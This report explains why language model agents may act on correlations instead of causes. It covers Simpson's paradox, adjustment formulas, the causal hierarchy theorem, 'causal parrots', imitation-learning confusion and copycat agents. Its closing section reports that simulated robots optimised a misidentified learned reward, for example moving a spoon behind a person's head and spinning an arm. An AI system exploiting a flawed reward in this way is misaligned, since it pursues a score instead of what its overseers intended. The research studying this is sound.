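# Do language model agents act on correlations? Causal knowledge learned from observational text

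## What it means to act on a correlation

A language model agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as tool calls, experiments or recommendations, and sees their results. The model has learned mostly from text in which people report what they saw, did and concluded. Such text describes many things that occur together without one causing the other. But an action is worth taking only if it causes the desired result. This report is about how often these agents choose actions that merely accompany good outcomes, and what in their training or environment makes this mistake more or less likely.

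### A firm that phones its customers

Suppose a firm phones customers to persuade them to stay, and its records cover 2,000 people. Before making any calls, staff marked half of these customers as at risk of leaving. They phoned most of the at-risk customers and few of the rest.

| Customers | Retention call | Number | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | Yes | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| At risk | No | 200 | 100 (50%) |
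| Safe | Yes | 200 | 190 (95%) |
| Safe | No | 800 | 720 (90%) |

Without the first column, the calls look harmful. Of the 1,000 customers who got a call, 67% stayed, compared with 82% of the 1,000 who didn't. Within each group, however, the called customers were more likely to stay, by 10 percentage points among the at-risk and 5 among the safe. The totals reverse because 80% of the called customers were at risk to begin with, compared with 20% of the others. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

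If the firm called everyone, and the other customers in each group responded as the called ones did, 60% of the at-risk half and 95% of the safe half would stay, or 77.5% overall. If it called nobody, 70% would stay, compared with 74.5% under the existing practice. An agent that had correctly learned that called customers leave more often than others would stop the calls, and the firm would lose 90 more customers out of 2,000 than it does now.

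### Seeing and doing

P(Y | X) is the probability of an outcome Y among cases where X happens to hold. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X from outside, so that its usual causes no longer decide its value. For the firm, P(stay | call) is 67% and P(stay | do(call)) is 77.5%. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), a chapter of a statistics textbook, illustrates the difference with ice cream sales, which rise and fall with violent crime because hot weather increases both. Closing every ice cream shop would stop the weather from affecting sales but would not change the crime rate.

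Hot weather is a confounder there, a common cause that makes two things vary together. In the retention case the confounder is the customer's risk of leaving, which prompts the call and also lowers the chance of staying. If the records contain the confounder, an analyst can remove its influence by calculation, and the reasoning that Pearl and colleagues give for this is short. Write z for the risk group. Two quantities stay the same when the firm starts calling everybody: the share of customers in each group, P(z), since a phone call today cannot change who was at risk yesterday, and the response of each group to a call, P(y | x, z), since a customer reacts to the call and not to the rule that triggered it. What does change is that calls no longer depend on risk. Averaging the group results over the whole customer base then gives the adjustment formula:

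P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

For calls this is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.775. The misleading 67% comes from weighting the same two response rates by the mix of customers whom staff chose to phone, 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2. Dividing each count of stayers by the chance that a customer of that type got a call (the "propensity score") also gives 0.775: 480 / 0.8 + 190 / 0.2 = 1,550 stayers out of 2,000.

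A finer breakdown can also give a wrong answer. In the textbook chapter's second drug example, the third variable is blood pressure at the end of the study. The drug works partly by changing blood pressure, so adjusting for it gives a wrong answer. The firm would make the same error if it compared called and uncalled customers with the same level of satisfaction, measured after the calls. A table of numbers doesn't show whether a column is a cause or a consequence of the action, so an analyst or an agent has to know that from elsewhere.

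Two other structures produce misleading correlations. In reverse causation, the outcome causes the supposed cause. If the firm logged every conversation with a customer who called to cancel as a "retention call", the decision to leave would produce the call. Pearl and colleagues cite press reports that texting makes teenagers shallow, based on a study that found only a correlation. Shallow teenagers may text more, or a common factor may cause both.

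Selection bias arises from the way cases enter the record. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004), a paper in epidemiology, traces its many forms to one structure, in which the analyst looks only at cases that share a common effect of two variables, one tied to the treatment and the other to the outcome. Suppose staff write an account note only when they have phoned a customer or when a customer has left. The notes then cover all 1,000 called customers, 67% of whom stayed, and the 180 uncalled customers who left. An agent that read only the notes would find no uncalled customers who stayed and would conclude that the calls were extremely effective. Splitting the notes by risk group would not help, because the uncalled customers who stayed are missing from both groups.

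### How far adjustment can be trusted

The 77.5% depends on the assumption that, within each risk group, people who got a call were otherwise just as likely to stay as people who did not. The table cannot confirm this. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a review of the field's main frameworks, call this the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Their example is a job-training programme whose participants have more education and stronger motivation than other people and would have found work more easily anyway. Education is recorded but motivation usually isn't, and adjusting for education alone would still attribute the effect of motivation to the programme.

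It is hard to say how often this spoils real estimates. The online essay *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* is pessimistic, and cites a 1987 study by Fraker and Maynard that compared standard regression estimates for government job programmes with randomised results. For one programme, none of 12 estimates came reasonably close to the experimental effect, and for another, 4 of 12 did. The essay also argues that few correlations will be useful causes, because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables make 45 pairs and forty make 780. In a densely connected world, most of those pairs will correlate through indirect paths, but only a few will contain something one can change that causes something one wants. The essay acknowledges that it has no proof of this, and two job programmes are thin support for a general rate, but the direction of its warning still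 seems right.

Random assignment avoids the problem. If a coin flip determines who gets a call, the customer's risk, motivation and other traits don't influence the choice, so P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)). *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports a trial of this kind at a South American mobile phone company. The trial randomly assigned 54,089 customers to receive a call recommending a plan that would have saved them money, and 10,058 to receive no call. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the called group left, compared with 6.4% of the others.

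So the calls did drive customers away at that company. The researchers attribute this to the calls overcoming customers' inertia and drawing attention to how much they had been overspending. The calls offered a different, higher-priced plan, so the result does not carry over to every retention call. But an agent that stopped these calls would have been right, and "called customers leave" would have been a sound reason if it came from the trial. At another firm, the same statement could describe a confounded correlation.

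Knowing who is likely to leave is not enough to decide whom to call either, because the firm needs to know how much difference a call makes for each type of customer. In the invented case, the at-risk customers also gain more from a call, 10 points against 5, so it makes sense to phone them first. Real at-risk customers do not always gain more. Ascarza's later article "Retention Futility" used two field experiments, at a North American membership organisation and a Middle Eastern phone company, to compare targeting by risk with targeting by likely response to the offer. The American Marketing Association, in *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*, reports that targeting by likely response lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than targeting by risk, and that contacting the riskiest customers sometimes increased departures. *Guardrailed Uplift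 Targeting* (2025) describes a similar pattern at a subscription business, where customers with very low retention scores reacted badly to retention messages.

### Three levels of question

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he and Dana Mackenzie later named the ladder of causation. The first level, association, covers questions such as how likely a called customer is to stay. The second, intervention, covers how many customers would stay if the firm called everyone. The third, counterfactuals, covers whether a particular customer who left after a call would have stayed without it. Observations cannot answer second-level questions without assumptions about what causes what, and experiments alone are not in general enough to answer third-level ones. Even if the firm had randomised its calls, and 60% of called at-risk customers stayed against 50% of those not called,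 this could mean that calls save 10% of these customers and repel nobody, or that they save 50% and repel 40%. The experiment cannot distinguish the two because no one observes the same customer both with and without the call. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the upper two levels with a bet on a coin flip that pays $10,000 for a correct guess. Guessing heads instead of tails has no effect on average winnings, but someone who guessed heads and lost would have won $10,000 by guessing tails. Choosing an action mostly requires answering second-level questions, while explaining a particular failure afterwards often requires answering third-level ones.

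### How an agent is made

An agent's beliefs about actions come from different sources at different stages of its training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a common order: pretraining, further training on selected material and on long documents, then supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a word in a text, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual continuation more probable. The text comes largely from the web. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes a crawler that collects training data from public sites. If the training data included the retention firm's account histories, a model would learn that histories mentioning a call end in a cancellation more often than the rest, which is correct as a prediction of text.

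Supervised fine-tuning continues training on demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task done well. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, an existing open model, on 100,000 such examples produced the agent with the highest average score over seven benchmarks among agents in its size class trained on open data. The model again learns by prediction, this time of the demonstrator's next step. This can introduce two errors. In causal confusion, the model relies on things that accompany the expert's action instead of on the action's causes. In self-delusion, it treats its own action as evidence of what only the expert knew.

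Training on preferences comes next. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the predecessor of Olmo 3, describes tuning on synthetic judgements of which answer is better, and Anthropic also employs crowd workers to choose between outputs. Someone who compares two retention plans this way judges how they read, without checking with customers whether either plan works.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on rewards for the consequences of its own actions. In the OLMo 2 recipe the rewards are "verifiable", meaning that a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code. *AgenticQwen* (2026) describes the extension to agents, in which training improves decisions that include both reasoning and tool calls. This is the first stage at which the model acts and receives a response. If the agent placed the calls, and did so without regard to risk, the data would no longer reflect the sales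 staff's old habits.

Finally, developers connect the trained model to tools and often to a memory. A surrounding program, the harness, passes the model's commands to a database or a telephone system, returns the results, and may store notes for later sessions. During ordinary use the weights usually stay fixed, so the agent can learn about its own calls only from those results and notes. Because the harness can affect a model's score, *OpenThoughts-Agent* tested each model in two harnesses and kept the better score.

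### What counts as the error

Agents fail for many reasons, and a bad decision alone is not enough to identify the reason. A failure counts as acting on a correlation only if the agent chose the action because of an association, the association is not causal, and better causal information would have changed the choice.

The retention agent meets all three conditions if it stops the calls because 67% of called customers stayed, compared with 82% of the rest, and would have kept the calls had it known their effect within each risk group. Testers can check this by rerunning the agent on different records, which would be impractical with a human manager. They can keep the response rates in the table but change whom the staff called, so that 200 at-risk and 800 safe customers got calls. Now 88% of called customers stayed, compared with 58% of the rest, while the effect of calling everyone is still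 7.5 points. An agent that stops the calls on the first set of records and expands them on the second is following the association. To test the last condition, testers can give the agent the breakdown by risk, or the result of a randomised trial, and check whether its decision changes over repeated runs.

Other failures can look like acting on a correlation. An agent might set up the adjustment formula correctly, get 67.5% instead of 77.5% because of an arithmetic mistake, and stop the calls because 67.5 is less than 70. It might invent a churn figure that appears in no record. Its search might be incomplete, so that it estimates three of the firm's twelve possible offers correctly but misses the best one. None of these is a causal error, but a benchmark that scores only the final decision will count them together with causal errors.

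The last condition also excludes an agent told to cut telephone costs regardless of retention, since no finding about calls would change what it does. Nor does the condition cover forecasting. Someone who wants to know how many customers will leave next month under the present calling practice will predict better by using "got a call" as a warning sign.

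## What text can teach a model about causes

A misleading correlation can help a model predict the next words of a text very well, so pretraining has no built-in pressure to remove it. Larger models trained on more text predict better, and in 2022 AI safety researchers argued over whether their causal mistakes would also disappear.

### Shorts, ice cream and sun

Suppose people wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny, and a model is trained on records of clothing and purchases but not of the weather. When the sun is out, someone in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time, and otherwise 25% of the time. How well shorts predict ice cream depends on the climate. In a place where 80% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, someone in shorts buys ice cream 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 77% of the time. Where only 20% of those days are sunny, the figure is 38%. A model trained on equal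 amounts of data from both places will predict 57.5%, which is wrong in both. More data from the same mixture won't help, and adding more places only moves the average. To do better, the model needs data on the weather, or at least on which place each record comes from.

This error only produces a bad forecast until developers turn the predictor into an agent. Then it can lead to a bad decision, because putting on shorts doesn't make people want ice cream. If anything, it makes them want it less by keeping them cooler. An agent that handed out shorts to sell ice cream would be acting on a correlation in the full sense defined above. The pessimists concluded that large models trained on fixed datasets may stay confused in this way about much of the world. The confusion would show mainly after deployment, when the model's own actions create situations missing from its training data. Further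 training might fix it, but the pessimists considered this the most uncertain part of the question.

Some critics replied that training a model to predict data amounts to compressing it, because better prediction allows a shorter encoding. A shallow rule such as "shorts lead to ice cream" compresses some of the data but fails on the exceptions. As the data cover more about shorts, ice cream and the sun, fewer strategies compress all of it well, and the true causal structure is always among them. A deep network might also infer a hidden variable such as "sunny weather" from the other variables without observing it. The pessimists answered that a model can guess at such a variable but can't confirm the guess from a fixed dataset. Someone cited Mendel, who inferred hereditary factors he never saw, but he did so through experiments in which he crossed pea plants.

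The true causal structure may be only one of many good ways to compress the data, and training may find a different one, which weakens the compression argument. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about observations, but the description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. This gap remains even with infinite observational data, and the shortest summary of the data leaves out the causal structure. These systems are worst cases, so they don't show how often ordinary systems behave this way.

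The other main reply, that models read what people write about causes, is harder to dismiss. Text contains general lessons, like "correlation is not causation", and particular facts, like "the moon causes tides". People get much of their causal knowledge this way, and few people who know that smoking causes cancer have run a study. The pessimists agreed that models would learn to imitate such talk, but doubted that they would learn to reason with it reliably. They doubted even more that reading about causes would change how a model works internally. A simpler problem is that a model that can explain confounding perfectly may still have no data on the weather.

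### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

The pessimists' mathematical argument rests on a theorem about structural causal models. Such a model lists the variables of a system and gives an equation for each, v = f(pa, u), where pa is the variable's direct causes and u is background factors outside the model. It also gives the probabilities of the background factors. The intervention do(X) replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged, so anyone who has the whole model can compute the effect of any action. Usually nobody has the whole model, and the analyst sees only the data the system produces.

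*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses two small systems to show why observational data may not be enough to determine a treatment's effect. In both systems, half the patients take a treatment, half recover, and the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the records. In the first system, the treatment does nothing. In the second, a quarter of patients would recover only if treated, and those patients never take the treatment. Treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the first system and raise it to 75% in the second. Because both systems produce the same records, an analyst can't work out which system the records came from, however many there are.

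The causal hierarchy theorem generalises this. If someone draws a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, there is zero probability that the answers on one level of Pearl's ladder determine the answers to every question on the next. For the step from observation to intervention, this holds without exception. Every system has an alternative model that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the variables in a system depend on each other, for example, one can build an alternative in which a single hidden factor drives them all, so that setting one leaves the rest unchanged. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also shows that, without assumptions, observations never determine the effects of every intervention.

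This rules out a general method for inferring effects from observations alone, however large the model or the dataset. Causal inference from observations is still possible, but it requires assumptions that supply some knowledge about interventions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. The adjustment formula worked for the retention calls only because of such assumptions.

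Another of their examples shows where such knowledge might come from. Doctors in an invented population prescribe a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. Only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure, and only they benefit from the drug. The records show that 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. Overall survival is 44% under the doctors' existing practice, but it would be 40% if nobody took the drug and 25% if everybody did. An agent would recommend the drug to everybody if it saw only treatments and outcomes, but not if it had also read a pharmacology paper explaining whom the drug harms.

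### Parrots of causal facts

Training text includes many such papers. It also includes trial reports, accident investigations and accounts of what happened when an engineer changed one setting and kept the others fixed. The phone company trial described earlier is interventional evidence whether one runs it or reads about it. A language model's training data are observational in the sense that the model received them without intervening, but the theorem is about records of the variables whose effects are in question.

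Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" and define it formally. They start with a correlation across countries (r = 0.791) between chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates per head, which national wealth probably explains. Data on chocolate and prizes can't settle whether eating more chocolate would produce more laureates. But a second system could have as its variable a causal diagram of the first, such as one printed in an encyclopedia. A reader who merely observes that variable learns that no arrow runs from chocolate to prizes, and hence that P(prizes | do(chocolate)) equals P(prizes). They call the second system a "meta" structural causal model, because observing it is enough to answer interventional questions about another system.

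"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" conjectures that language models get causal questions right only because the training text contained the causal fact, the fact was correlated with questions about it, and repeating it minimised the training error. Such a model, which the paper calls a "causal parrot", will also repeat false claims, since what people write about causes may be false.

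Proving the conjecture would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the text and showing that reciting those facts best satisfies the training objective. Zečević and colleagues considered both infeasible, and tested only whether models give the answers one would expect to find in their training data. The models they tested are now old. On 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right, Aleph Alpha's Luminous 50% and Meta's OPT 20%. Worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-3 to 100% and the other two to 75% and 80%. But those two mostly gave the same answer every time, and "yes" was correct for 75% of the questions. When the researchers asked about every pair of variables in six systems with published causal diagrams, the answers were noisy and GPT-3's changed with the wording.

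The best support for the conjecture comes from a test with ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. The researchers took 16,567 pairs of causes and effects from it, converted them into numerical representations with an OpenAI model, and answered each new question by finding the most similar stored statement. ConceptNet contains "smoking causes cancer" almost word for word, and the method got that link right in all five wordings. The method was unreliable where the researchers could not find a related fact in the database. The test shows that looking up stated facts can produce correct causal answers, but not that language models answer this way.

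The paper that proposed the parrot view also reports a result that is hard to reconcile with it. After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-4 correctly answered every question in a set about short causal chains, including some about invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". It can't have learned what a Quab causes from a web page. The parrot view could be defended by saying that the rule for chaining causes together is a memorised fact, but then "reciting" includes much of what people normally call reasoning, and it becomes hard to say what result would count against the conjecture.

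The optimistic case at the time came from Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan (2023), who reported high accuracy for language models on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. The task is to identify the cause in each of 108 pairs, such as altitude and temperature. Statistical methods use the measurements, whereas the language models could score well from the variable names alone, which raises the objection that they remembered the answers. Zečević and colleagues add that the dataset's creators do not guarantee all of its answers, and that some pairs are strange, such as the time at which someone took weekly measurements and the protein content of cows' milk. They also say that Kıcıman's group accepted correlations between stated causal facts as a reasonable explanation for the scores.

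A remembered fact can still be useful to an agent. If many texts correctly report that an action works, an agent that relies on them will choose well, and Zečević and colleagues themselves note that a causal fact is equally good wherever it came from. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) use such knowledge in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, where a small language model proposes experiments. They write that a model given variables with meaningful names, such as "unemployment rate" and "federal funds rate", favours economically plausible interventions before any training on the task. But an agent can't recall facts about a system nobody has written about, such as one firm's customers. It has to discover them itself, and the question is whether it can learn how to do that from text.

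### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a system can learn to experiment just by predicting what an expert experimenter does. Their main setting has five variables, A to E, whose causal links change in every episode. The expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the others. It then gets a goal, such as making E as large as possible, works out from its results which variable to set, and sets it. The learner, a small transformer network, learned to predict the expert's next action from a very large number of these episodes, without ever acting itself during training.

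The researchers ensured that D never influenced E in any training episode, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. At test time, the learner chose its own actions in systems where D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. It set each variable in turn, as the expert had done, detected the new connection, and came close to the best possible reward. A learner that had instead memorised which variables matter would have ignored D.

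Simpler rules could also have earned some reward, so the researchers compared the learner's choices with four of them. One repeats whichever action gave the highest value of the goal variable during exploration, and another picks the variable that changed the goal most. The other two use only correlations, one controlling for the remaining variables and one not. The learner's choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched any of these rules. In a further experiment, a learner that could observe but not intervene at test time failed the task.

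Testing everything is impractical in a larger system, so another experiment used ten variables and a cue that marked the five that mattered in each episode. The learner was tested on combinations of variables that it had never seen experiments on. It soon learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the irrelevant ones alone.

Explanations became important in a harder, visual task. The learner saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, only one of these features mattered, and the learner got a reward for picking the object that was unique in that feature. The learner was not told which feature mattered, but could transform objects to find out. During training, it also had to predict short explanations of the results, for example that the hidden feature was shape and that this object was uniquely square. Learners that did not have to predict explanations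 learned the task less readily and generalised less well.

Explanations could even undo confounding. In one version of the training data, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so a learner could not tell from the rewards alone which feature mattered. Learners that had to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when no object was unique in all three, and those that had to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanation in effect supplied the causal assumption that the data lacked, and would do so just as effectively if it were wrong.

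Finally, the researchers gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked episodes in which only two of the three features ever mattered, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could handle the third feature only when the worked episodes included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also selected the episodes by how well the model did with them on the two familiar features, so the result is better evidence of what the model can do with a strong prompt than of what it does unprompted.

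Lampinen and colleagues conclude only that passive training does not in itself prevent a model from learning to find and use causes, provided that the data include interventions and the model can intervene later. Their systems were small, had no feedback loops and allowed few possible experiments. They expect active training to produce more robust strategies, and say that confounding remains a real problem for passive learners. Their expert's data are also easier to learn from than web text, because the expert experiments systematically in every episode, discovers everything it needs in full view of the learner, and then chooses well. People often write about their decisions without mentioning everything they based them on, and imitating such text can lead to causal confusion and self-delusion.

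### Text that overstates causes

A model that learns causes from what people write also learns their mistakes. In *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2026) measured one kind of mistake, a mismatch between the causal claims in medical guidelines and those in the studies they cite. They took 300 statements about non-drug treatment and prevention from four sets of diabetes guidelines, issued by American, European and international medical bodies. They rated how strongly each statement claimed causation, from 0 for a mere correlation to 3 for an explicit causal claim, and then rated the studies that each causal statement cited.

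Of the 300 statements, 114 made causal claims, 76 of them strong ones. Thirty-one of the 114 (27%) claimed stronger causation than any study cited to support them. Twenty-nine of 83 recommendations (35%) also depended on stronger causation than any of the sampled statements supporting them. For example, one guideline recommends considering motivational interviewing to change patients' behaviour. The strongest sampled statement supporting this is that patients' motivation includes how susceptible to illness they feel and how severe they expect the consequences to be, which is not a claim that interviewing has any effect.

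In the original studies, only 3 of 38 recommendations in the abstracts and 7 of 72 in the main texts went further than the stated findings. So most of this exaggeration happened when someone else summarised the research.

These ratings measure wording, and an overstated claim can still be true. Several weak studies may together justify a strong statement, which the method could not take into account. The evidence on non-drug treatment of diabetes is also especially open to bias. But a language model learns from wording. Training to predict text rewards the model in the same way for predicting the guideline's confident sentence and the study's cautious one, and does not indicate which is better supported. A model could correct for this only if it had learned to judge the evidence behind a claim separately from how firmly people state it.

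### Recognising good evidence

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They built 96,000 forecasting problems from published biological data in three fields. Each problem gives the model a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells, and up to 16 results from related experiments. The model must then give the probability that the direct test, which it does not see, supported the hypothesis. Two of the fields, which study the effects of drugs on cells and of switching off genes, use interventions. The third, which links genetic variants to human traits, is observational.

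GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could often tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. In a random pair with one of each, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the supported hypothesis higher about 74% of the time and Opus 5 about 75%, where guessing gives 50%. But neither model's probabilities had a significantly lower squared error than answering 50% every time, which matches the share of hypotheses that were true. On average, the models' probabilities were too low. Telling them that half of the hypotheses were true helped modestly with this but made their rankings worse.

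All the models also overreacted to individual results. The most extreme case was Qwen3, an open model. When it answered without reasoning first, it changed its estimates by about eight times as much as the outcomes justified. On the drug problems, every model gave too little weight to results from different drugs that work by the same mechanism, and all but the specially trained ones gave too much to broad summaries that were only indirectly relevant. Someone reasoning about causes would do the reverse, because a shared mechanism is a reason to expect similar effects.

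The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities, which helped a great deal. The best version ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time, and its error was clearly lower than that of always answering 50%. The models had more trouble choosing experiments. When asked directly which result to look at first, no model made choices that reduced uncertainty by more than 0.062 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for random choices, and the newly trained model did no better than the others. When a program used the trained model's probabilities to calculate which experiment would be most informative, its choices reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits.

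The test is limited evidence about causal judgement. The models saw tidy summaries of results and never had to notice a confounder in a badly designed study. In the genetic problems, a hypothesis counted as true if the statistical association was strong enough, whether or not the variant caused the trait. The benefit of training was also partly specific to each field. A model trained on two fields and tested on the third still gave well-calibrated probabilities, but it could no longer tell which hypotheses in the new field were more likely.

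## How imitating experts goes wrong

Most text is something a person chose to write, so a model already learns to imitate people when it learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations continues this. A model can predict an expert's next action very well and still act badly, through either causal confusion or self-delusion. Causal confusion can occur even when the learner observes everything the expert relied on, and giving the learner less information can fix it. Self-delusion arises when the expert knew something the learner can't observe, so it goes away when the learner has more information.

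### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two versions of a driving network that learn from the same recordings of a human driver. Version A sees the road and the dashboard. Version B has the same design, but its view of the dashboard is blank. Both predict the driver's actions accurately on the recordings. On the road, B drives well and A does not, because the dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts a while, so a lit indicator is an excellent sign that the driver is braking now, and A learned to brake when the light is on. When A drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, and it doesn't brake because the light is off.

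In the formal version, the learner sees a state X with variables X₁ to Xₙ, and the expert takes an action A. Some unknown subset of the variables causes A, and the rest are nuisance variables, like the brake light. The previous state and action are a confounder. For example, a pedestrian made the driver brake a moment ago, which turned on the light, and the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still there. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, estimates P(A | X) from the recordings. Once the learner drives, its own actions produce the next state, and the correlation between the light and the right action no longer holds. The learner needs P(A | do(X)), which describes how the expert would act if someone set the variables from outside. Switching on the light by hand, for example, would not make the driver brake.

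Held-out recordings can't reveal the problem, because the expert is driving in those too. To show this, de Haan and colleagues ran two versions of each of five simple tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. The learner could see the expert's previous action in only one version, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. With the previous action visible, learners needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the learners that saw it predicted the expert's held-out moves better but scored lower in play.

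They also cite an earlier experiment by another group, in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given its car's recent positions predicted driving it hadn't been trained on better than a network without them (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although collisions varied a lot.

### Testing candidate causes by acting

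Each input either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, so n inputs allow 2ⁿ causal graphs. With 30 inputs that is more than a billion, too many to train a separate policy for each. de Haan and colleagues instead train one network for all of them. At each training step, a random mask G of ones and zeros blanks out some of the inputs, and the network receives what is left together with the mask:

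π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here ⊙ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask. After training, setting the mask to match a graph gives the policy for that graph. The demonstrations alone don't show which mask is right, so the learner collects new evidence in the last step. It can run policies with different masks, record the total reward of each run, and use a regression to estimate which inputs help. Or it can ask an expert what they would do in the states where the candidate policies disagree most.

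On the hill and hopping tasks, running the policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes, and the learner then performed almost as well as one that had never seen the misleading input. On the hopping robot, another method that also learns by acting needed about 1,500 episodes. For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Running the policies then eliminated the harm from the misleading input in two games and reduced it in the third. In Pong, the chosen mask kept the ball and paddles and dropped the symbol for the previous action. Asking the expert didn't help in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well.

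The method needs each input to stand for one thing. When the researchers scrambled the three inputs of the hill task into mixtures, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with test runs and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. They had also added the misleading inputs themselves. A text prompt has no short list of separate variables to mask, so it is unclear how to apply the method to a language model.

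### Repeating the last action

In those tests the misleading input was always the expert's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 300 video frames and then drives for 300 more. A policy that repeats whatever the driver did in the previous frame is wrong only once, when the light turns green, but if it controlled the car it would wait there forever. A learner can take this shortcut when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can work out the previous one, for instance by comparing the last two frames.

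Wen and colleagues tested whether imitators controlling six simulated robots copied their own past actions. The imitators saw the robot's joint positions at the last two moments. If an imitator copies itself, its next action should be easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's next action is from the expert's past actions. The imitators' actions were easier to predict for all six robots. For the hopping robot, the squared error of these predictions was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator. Imitators with more predictable actions tended to earn less reward. Some imitators controlling a running robot never started to move.

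The researchers' remedy adds a second network as an opponent. The imitator turns its input into an internal summary and chooses its next action from that. The opponent is trained to predict the previous action from the summary, while the imitator is trained to make that prediction harder. The opponent also receives the next action, so training doesn't reward the imitator for discarding information about the past that it needs to choose that action. A further penalty discourages extra information in the summary. On a walking robot, the reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428. On a humanoid robot, it rose only from 565 to 671, compared with the expert's 4,963. The method did not yet improve results significantly with camera images.

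On the hopping robot, a version without the further penalty made about ten times the ordinary imitator's error in predicting the expert's next action (0.0095 against 0.0009), but earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293). Hiding the past altogether, though, made imitators do worse on five of the six robots than letting them see two moments, because a single set of joint positions doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

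A language model agent's prompt usually contains its earlier tool calls, including the most recent one. If its demonstrations contain long runs of similar calls, each call will predict the next one well. These experiments make it reasonable to worry that the agent will learn to repeat its last call, but they don't test whether it does.

### Confusion in learned rewards

Preference tuning can also introduce this error. People compare pairs of behaviours, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers B to A is exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is the score. Reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour with a high score. Any feature that accompanies preferred behaviour can raise the score, whether or not people care about it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024)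 calls this reward confusion and distinguishes it from cases where the policy goes wrong under a correct reward, as in the game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right during training and agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. A program made the comparisons from the true reward without mistakes, and the reward model's input included all the relevant information.

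| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned a signed distance, which falls as the spoon approaches the mouth and keeps falling as it goes past. A spoon behind the person's head therefore scores better than one in the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the head. In the reaching task, fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training examples, and the robot folded its arm and spun. This policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the successful one scored 3.4, so the fault was in the reward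 rather than the search.

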